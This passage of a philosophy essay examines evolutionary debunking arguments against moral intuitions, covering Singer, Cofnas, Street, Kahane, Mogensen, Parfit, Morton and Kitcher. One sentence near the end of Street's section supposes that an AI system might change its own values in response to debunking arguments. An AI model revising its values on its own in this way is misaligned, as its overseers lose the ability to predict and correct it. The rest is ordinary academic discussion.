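Greene, whose brain-imaging research Singer relies on, has also argued that deontological judgements are less justified than utilitarian ones. But the psychological evidence for Singer's argument has weakened since 2005. Singer thought that people who approved of pushing the man had used reasoning to overcome an emotion, and his main evidence was that they took longer to answer. Greene no longer thinks that either kind of judgement is reliably faster.

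*Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas, 2020) argues that there is also a gap between an evolved inclination and a moral belief. Its main example is the incest taboo. Selection may have given people an aversion to sex with those they grew up with, but the taboo forbids sex between siblings whether or not they grew up together. The aversion also concerns only a person's own conduct, while the taboo applies to everybody. Similarly, a mother's love for her children is different from the belief that all parents have a duty to put their own children first. Societies may have based the belief on this feeling, but Cofnas thinks the enforcement of rules contributed more. A rule that a group enforced is not necessarily more likely to be true than an instinct, but debunking it requires a different explanation of its origin.

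Selim Berker raised another objection in 2009. Even a perfect explanation of the trolley judgements would not show that they are mistaken unless physical closeness is morally irrelevant, a moral claim that no brain scan supports. Singer accepts that the data cannot prove any moral view without moral argument. To show that the rival explanation fails, he describes a version in which the side track loops back towards the five people and the trolley will stop only because it hits a large man lying on the loop. Diverting the trolley uses this man as a means, yet Singer says that most people consider it right. If so, a ban on using people as means doesn't fit their intuitions. This counts against one principle, but it doesn't show that there is no moral difference between the switch and the footbridge.

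Singer's argument also bears on premise 5, that reflection cannot remove the clashes without giving up values that people would keep. This premise counts against normative reduction only if people's considered judgements are evidence of what is right, as they are in reflective equilibrium. Singer rejects the comparison with scientific data because a scientist has to explain her observations and may not discard them at will, whereas the best theory of what people ought to do could contradict all their intuitions. He does not object to a reflective equilibrium wide enough to allow that, though he thinks it would no longer be a distinctive method. So he can grant that most people would refuse to give up their special concern for relatives, but deny that their refusal is evidence of what is right.

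### Whether impartial benevolence survives

If we discount intuitions because selection produced them, we need to know that selection did not also produce the utilitarian principle. Singer concedes that "five deaths are worse than one" may be an intuition too, but he considers it a rational one. His model is the axiom, from the nineteenth-century English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe.

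To Sidgwick, promoting one's own good seemed just as rational as promoting everyone's good impartially, and he never found a way to choose between the two principles. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer proposed in 2012 that evolution gives a reason to choose the impartial one. They accept an intuition as highly reliable if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently agree, and if there is no plausible explanation of it as the product of a process unconnected with truth. They think egoism fails the last test, since concern for one's own interests has obvious reproductive advantages. Impartial benevolence passes it, because a gene that made its carriers help everyone alike would benefit non-carriers as much as carriers. Singer adds that selection between whole species is too slow and too rare to have favoured a love of humanity.

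De Lazari-Radek and Singer still have to explain how anyone came to believe in impartial benevolence. They suggest people reached it by reasoning. Selection favoured the ability to reason because it helped people survive, but people can also use that ability where it doesn't help them survive, as mathematicians do.

Cofnas answers that every evolutionary explanation of a moral belief is speculative, because it describes how the belief could have arisen without showing that it did arise that way. If speculative explanations are not enough to debunk a belief, de Lazari-Radek and Singer have not debunked egoism or duties to relatives. If such explanations are enough, anyone can debunk impartial benevolence by finding one plausible evolutionary explanation of it, and Cofnas offers one.

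If Alexander is right that people have a motive to praise selflessness in their neighbours, children would grow up hearing people praise concern for everyone, and the belief that we ought to care about everyone could then spread whether or not it was true. This explanation is less well supported than the claim that selection favours helping kin, which biologists have confirmed in many species. But their evidence concerns behaviour, and Cofnas's point about incest also applies to kin, because a tendency to help relatives is not the same as a belief in a duty to help them. The contrast between the two principles is therefore smaller than de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument requires.

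### How far the debunking spreads

The philosopher Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that utilitarians cannot limit the argument to the judgements they reject. A utilitarian needs a view about what is good for people, for instance that pleasure is good and pain is bad. Natural selection explains why pain seems bad at least as well as it explains why one's own children seem special, since animals that did not mind injury left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits one of these judgements, it should discredit the other. That would leave only the instruction to count everybody's good equally. The woman would know that she had to treat her brother and the neighbour alike, but not whether eating is good for either of them.

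Her three rule systems, which cover kinship, suffering and agreements, illustrate the problem. If the evolutionary argument discredits only the kinship and agreement systems, which resemble kin selection and reciprocity, suffering gets all the weight and her morality becomes elegant. If it also discredits concern about suffering, she has nothing left to aggregate, so the argument helps utilitarianism only in the first case.

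A utilitarian can reply that people know agony is bad because they have felt it, and that no discovery about their ancestors could make them doubt this. This is partly convincing, because it is hard to imagine a fact about evolution that would make a toothache seem harmless. But many parents are equally certain that they owe something special to their children. The reply also proves less than the utilitarian needs. People may know that "my agony is bad for me" from feeling it, but nobody knows in the same way that "everybody has a reason to prevent anyone's agony".

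Kahane also observed that debunking only makes sense if there are moral truths independent of what people think. Dale and Saad make the comparison with etiquette. Table manners would have been different if history had gone differently, but this doesn't undermine them, because they depend on people's attitudes. In the fallback proposal, the woman's weights are attachments, and an attachment cannot turn out to be false. She can accept everything biologists say about kin selection and love her brother as much as before. A utilitarian who wants to use evolution against that love must first argue that independent moral truths exist, and evolution seems to threaten those too.

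### Street's dilemma for moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. The American philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that realists cannot explain how people could know such truths. She starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on people's values, such as the judgement that something is worth doing because it helps a family member. Realists must then explain how this influence relates to the independent truths.

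If the selection pressures that shaped moral beliefs had no relation to moral truth, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for them to have led people to it. If there was a relation, realists presumably have to say that ancestors who grasped moral truths had more descendants because they grasped them. Street thinks this is a poor scientific hypothesis, since a simpler one explains the same facts. People who believed that they should look after their children raised more children, whether or not the belief was true. Joyce similarly argues that moral judgement evolved to foster cooperation and that this explains it without any moral facts. He concludes that moral beliefs lack justification, whereas Street rejects realism and holds that what a person ought to do depends on what follows from that person's own values.

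One realist reply, which David Enoch developed in 2010, assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. On this view, selection pushed people towards values that promoted survival, and therefore towards roughly correct values, so the match is not a coincidence. Critics object that Enoch uses a moral belief to show that moral beliefs are reliable. He can answer that people also have to use their eyes to check their eyesight. But creatures with quite different values could defend them in the same way if those values had helped them survive.

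Other realists deny that selection explains as much as Street assumes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may believe in equal human dignity partly because they understand that humans have it, and may accept duties to distant strangers because they understand that pointless suffering is bad. Assuming in advance that evolution explains all such beliefs would beg the question. Mogensen adds that in biology, explanations from the distant past don't compete with explanations from a person's own lifetime. Selection may explain why humans have a capacity for moral judgement, while a particular woman's reasoning explains why she opposes slavery. These replies show that moral knowledge is possible if realism is true, but not that anyone has it.

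Mogensen thinks that the usual debunking arguments fail, but that a different one succeeds. Whales have horizontal tails and fish have vertical ones, although neither kind is better for swimming. Whales descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down, and selection adapted that motion for swimming. If people's moral outlook likewise reflects accidents of ancestry, then beings with another ancestry would have had another outlook, and it is hard to see why ours should be correct. Darwin made a similar suggestion in 1871, when he wrote that if humans had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

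This argument casts less doubt on impartial benevolence than on the duties of sisters, because a reasoning bee might still conclude that one bee's good matters no more than another's. But she might not, and we can't test this, so the argument depends on guesses about what such creatures would conclude after reflection.

Cofnas has more recently proposed a way that selection could be connected to moral truth. He builds on the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who thinks that coalitions of ordinary members controlled early human bands, deliberately making rules and punishing people who broke them. Over hundreds of thousands of years, people who found the rules easy to follow would have left more descendants, so humans would have evolved a conscience. Cofnas calls this process social selection. Unlike ordinary natural selection, it is guided by people with aims. If the members of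 a band had worked out that bullying was wrong and punished bullies for that reason, their descendants would have inherited the intuition that bullying is wrong, and they would have it because it is true.

This answers Street's claim that realists must choose between a coincidence and a poor hypothesis. Cofnas doubts that it happened. There is evidence that early humans made rules to protect their independence and advance their common interests, but people who don't want to be bullied have enough reason to punish bullies without knowing any independent moral truth. He concludes that moral facts explain nothing and that we should not believe in them. Some realists would reply that moral facts are facts about how people can live well together, so a band that pursued its common interests was learning about morality. Realists who say this give up the independence that Street's realists insist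 on. Their reply also does little to support a single principle, since there may be many ways to live well together.

According to Cofnas, the moral realist Michael Huemer argues that societies all over the world have moved towards liberal values, and that the best explanation is that people have discovered those values to be correct. Cofnas instead explains the trend by self-interest, which leads many people to favour liberal rules, and by prosperity, which reduces violence and makes it easier to sympathise with others. Both processes could operate whether or not liberalism was correct. So even if different societies came to agree on a few principles, their agreement alone would not show that the principles were true.

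Dale and Saad point out that these arguments matter for AI design, because anyone aligning an AI system with human values has to decide whether to include values that a debunking argument discredits. An AI system might also change its own values in response to such an argument.

### Is there a moral faculty to trust or distrust?

Many defenders of intuition think that people's spontaneous moral judgements contain wisdom that people cannot put into words. For example, the American bioethicist Leon Kass argued in 1997 that people's revulsion at human cloning is a reason to oppose it. In his lecture *Debunking Morality A Hodgepodge of Multipurpose Kludges*, Stich describes this as an old view, on which such judgements are sound unless something morally suspect interferes with them. He replies that if the kludge view is right, some of the competing systems behind these judgements did not evolve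 for moral purposes.

One of his examples is the research of Joshua Knobe, who found that moral judgements affect judgements about causes. In a well-known case, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk for the office assistants, and professors are supposed to buy their own. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs one and none are left. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not, although both took a pen. If people blame the professor because he caused the problem, but consider him the cause because he broke a rule, their judgement about the cause adds no independent support for blaming him.

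Stich's view is a problem for Singer as well. Singer describes intuitions as outdated responses that once suited life in small groups, which assumes that they evolved to handle the moral problems of that time. If some are instead side effects of mechanisms with other functions, they may never have suited any moral problem. This gives Singer another reason to distrust them, but it also undermines his simple division between evolved intuition and reason, because the judgement that five deaths are worse than one also relies on a mechanism that evolved for something else, perhaps for comparing quantities of food.

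It would then be better to examine the mechanisms one at a time, as Kelly recommends in *Moral Cheesecake, Evolved Psychology, and the Debunking Impulse*. If a mechanism is unreliable for moral judgement and we can identify the judgements it influences, we should give those judgements less weight. Disgust is a good candidate, because it probably evolved to keep people away from poison and parasites, and harmless foreigners easily arouse it. In a passage that Kelly quotes, Greene asked at what point correcting the "nearsightedness of human moral nature" starts to destroy that nature.

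On Kelly's approach, people should probably revise some of their values, but they would not necessarily end up with an elegant theory. Someone who stopped trusting disgust would still care about her family, fairness and suffering. Each of these concerns could pass or fail scrutiny independently, and there is no reason to expect exactly one to pass. The approach also needs a standard of reliability, which is hard to find because we can check a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, whereas we can check eyesight by measuring the object.

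### One morality or several

Parfit hoped that reflection would bring the main moral theories together. In *On What Matters* (2011), he compared Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists, who judge acts or rules by their results, to people "climbing the same mountain on different sides". He began with a Kantian test, under which people should follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. He argued that everyone could rationally choose the principles that would make things go best, because everyone has strong impartial reasons to want that outcome. Any other principles, he argued, would place on someone a burden she lacked sufficient reason to accept. He concluded that only the best principles pass the Kantian test, and he thought they were also the only ones that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, an act is wrong if and only if these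 principles forbid it.

If Parfit was right, one sentence unites three moral traditions that people had thought incompatible. But applying it to a case takes more than the facts, because one also has to judge what people could rationally will and reasonably reject. The principles that pass this test could also be numerous and full of exceptions, just as one purpose can produce a thick book of traffic rules. Susan Wolf, in her commentary on Parfit's book, saw no reason to assume that the traditions converge on a single theory.

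The pluralists agree with her. In *The disunity of the moral*, Morton (1996) argues that natural facts about human life explain why moral codes have authority but also make it impossible to derive a single best code. People gain by cooperating, by exploiting others who cooperate, and by recognising those who would exploit them. They are too clever to rely on fixed routines, but not clever enough to work out the best compromise between these aims each time, so they share a code. The code is in what Morton calls rough equilibrium, meaning that everybody would suffer if many people stopped following it. This gives the code its authority. Each person usually has reason to want more of the others to follow it, which sometimes gives her a reason to follow it herself.

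Many codes would meet this condition. Morton compares them to ledges above a swamp, with several peaks rising behind them and no highest peak in view. People can criticise their own code because they can see that another would satisfy more of their desires. But if they adopted it, their desires would change, and they would notice further possibilities they could not have imagined before. Moving to a better code can also make things worse at first. In Morton's example, a few people who behaved like modern capitalists in a feudal society would have ruined themselves, and a slightly larger number would have harmed everyone, though nearly everyone gained once the whole society had changed.

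Morton's argument is stronger against deriving a best code than against the existence of one. He believes that we can compare how well off different people are, and a utilitarian would say that we can therefore, in principle, compare the peaks. His best answer is that each society shapes the desires by which its people would measure success, so the result of the comparison depends on which society they live in.

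Philip Kitcher reaches a similar pluralism from a different theory of moral progress. As O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues explain in *Deus Ex Machina*, he treats ethics as a social technology. Early humans developed it because they were not responsive enough to each other's needs to live together easily, a problem he calls altruism failures. In his view, ethics progresses when it performs its functions better, and moral truths are the beliefs that people would keep through all further progress. But ethics acquired new functions as it solved old problems, and its functions can conflict. Kitcher then has to say which function should take priority, and he favours the original one.

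The clearest example of what these philosophers would keep and discard is a choice between family and strangers. Suppose that the woman has become better off and has a daughter. Her savings would pay for either a year at a good school for her daughter or medicine that would save three children in a distant province. Hardly any parent, even after long reflection, would agree to count their own child as just one among four. According to premise 5, people would keep this sort of partiality toward their own children.

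Singer would have the mother buy the medicine. He could still endorse parental love as useful, because children do badly without devoted adults, but he would reject the idea that being her daughter's mother is in itself a reason that could outweigh three lives.

Parfit would probably keep more of the parental duty, since things might go worse if parents generally stopped giving their own children priority, but he would limit it. In *Reasons and Persons* he had described cases where everyone loses by favouring their own. Suppose two mothers can each give either 2 units of benefit to their own daughter or 5 to the other's. If both put their own child first, each girl gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 5. Utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists could all agree on an exception for such cases. The case of the medicine is harder, because the parents in the distant province can give the woman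 nothing in return. The best principles might require her to pay for it, and Parfit would have to show that she could rationally will this too. The convergence he argues for therefore depends on how her reasons as a mother compare with her impartial ones, and the theories already disagreed about that.

Morton would keep both duties and drop the demand for a formula that ranks them. He notes that a rule may need one interpretation for dealings among a few people and another for dealings among very many. Parents who look after their own children maintain an arrangement that nearly everyone relies on, while duties to distant strangers may work better through taxes or organised relief. A society that raised all its children in common might be better still, but if only a few parents tried it, their children would lose one protector without gaining others. These considerations can give the woman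 reasons to respect both duties, but they don't settle what she should do with her savings.

Kitcher would count neglecting a daughter and neglecting dying strangers as altruism failures. Because he gives priority to the original function of ethics and extends it to everyone alive, he would probably keep the parental duty only as far as it leaves other people's children a fair chance in life. He defends his choice on the grounds that it is coherent and continues the existing ethical tradition. O'Connor and colleagues object that many unattractive codes are just as coherent. They grant that people cannot start again from nothing, but deny that this makes continuity a virtue. They also doubt his account of the original function, which may have included every kind of coordination, not only altruism. Parents have favoured their own children for as long as ethics has existed, so a mother who pays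 for the school can also claim that her code is coherent and continues the tradition.
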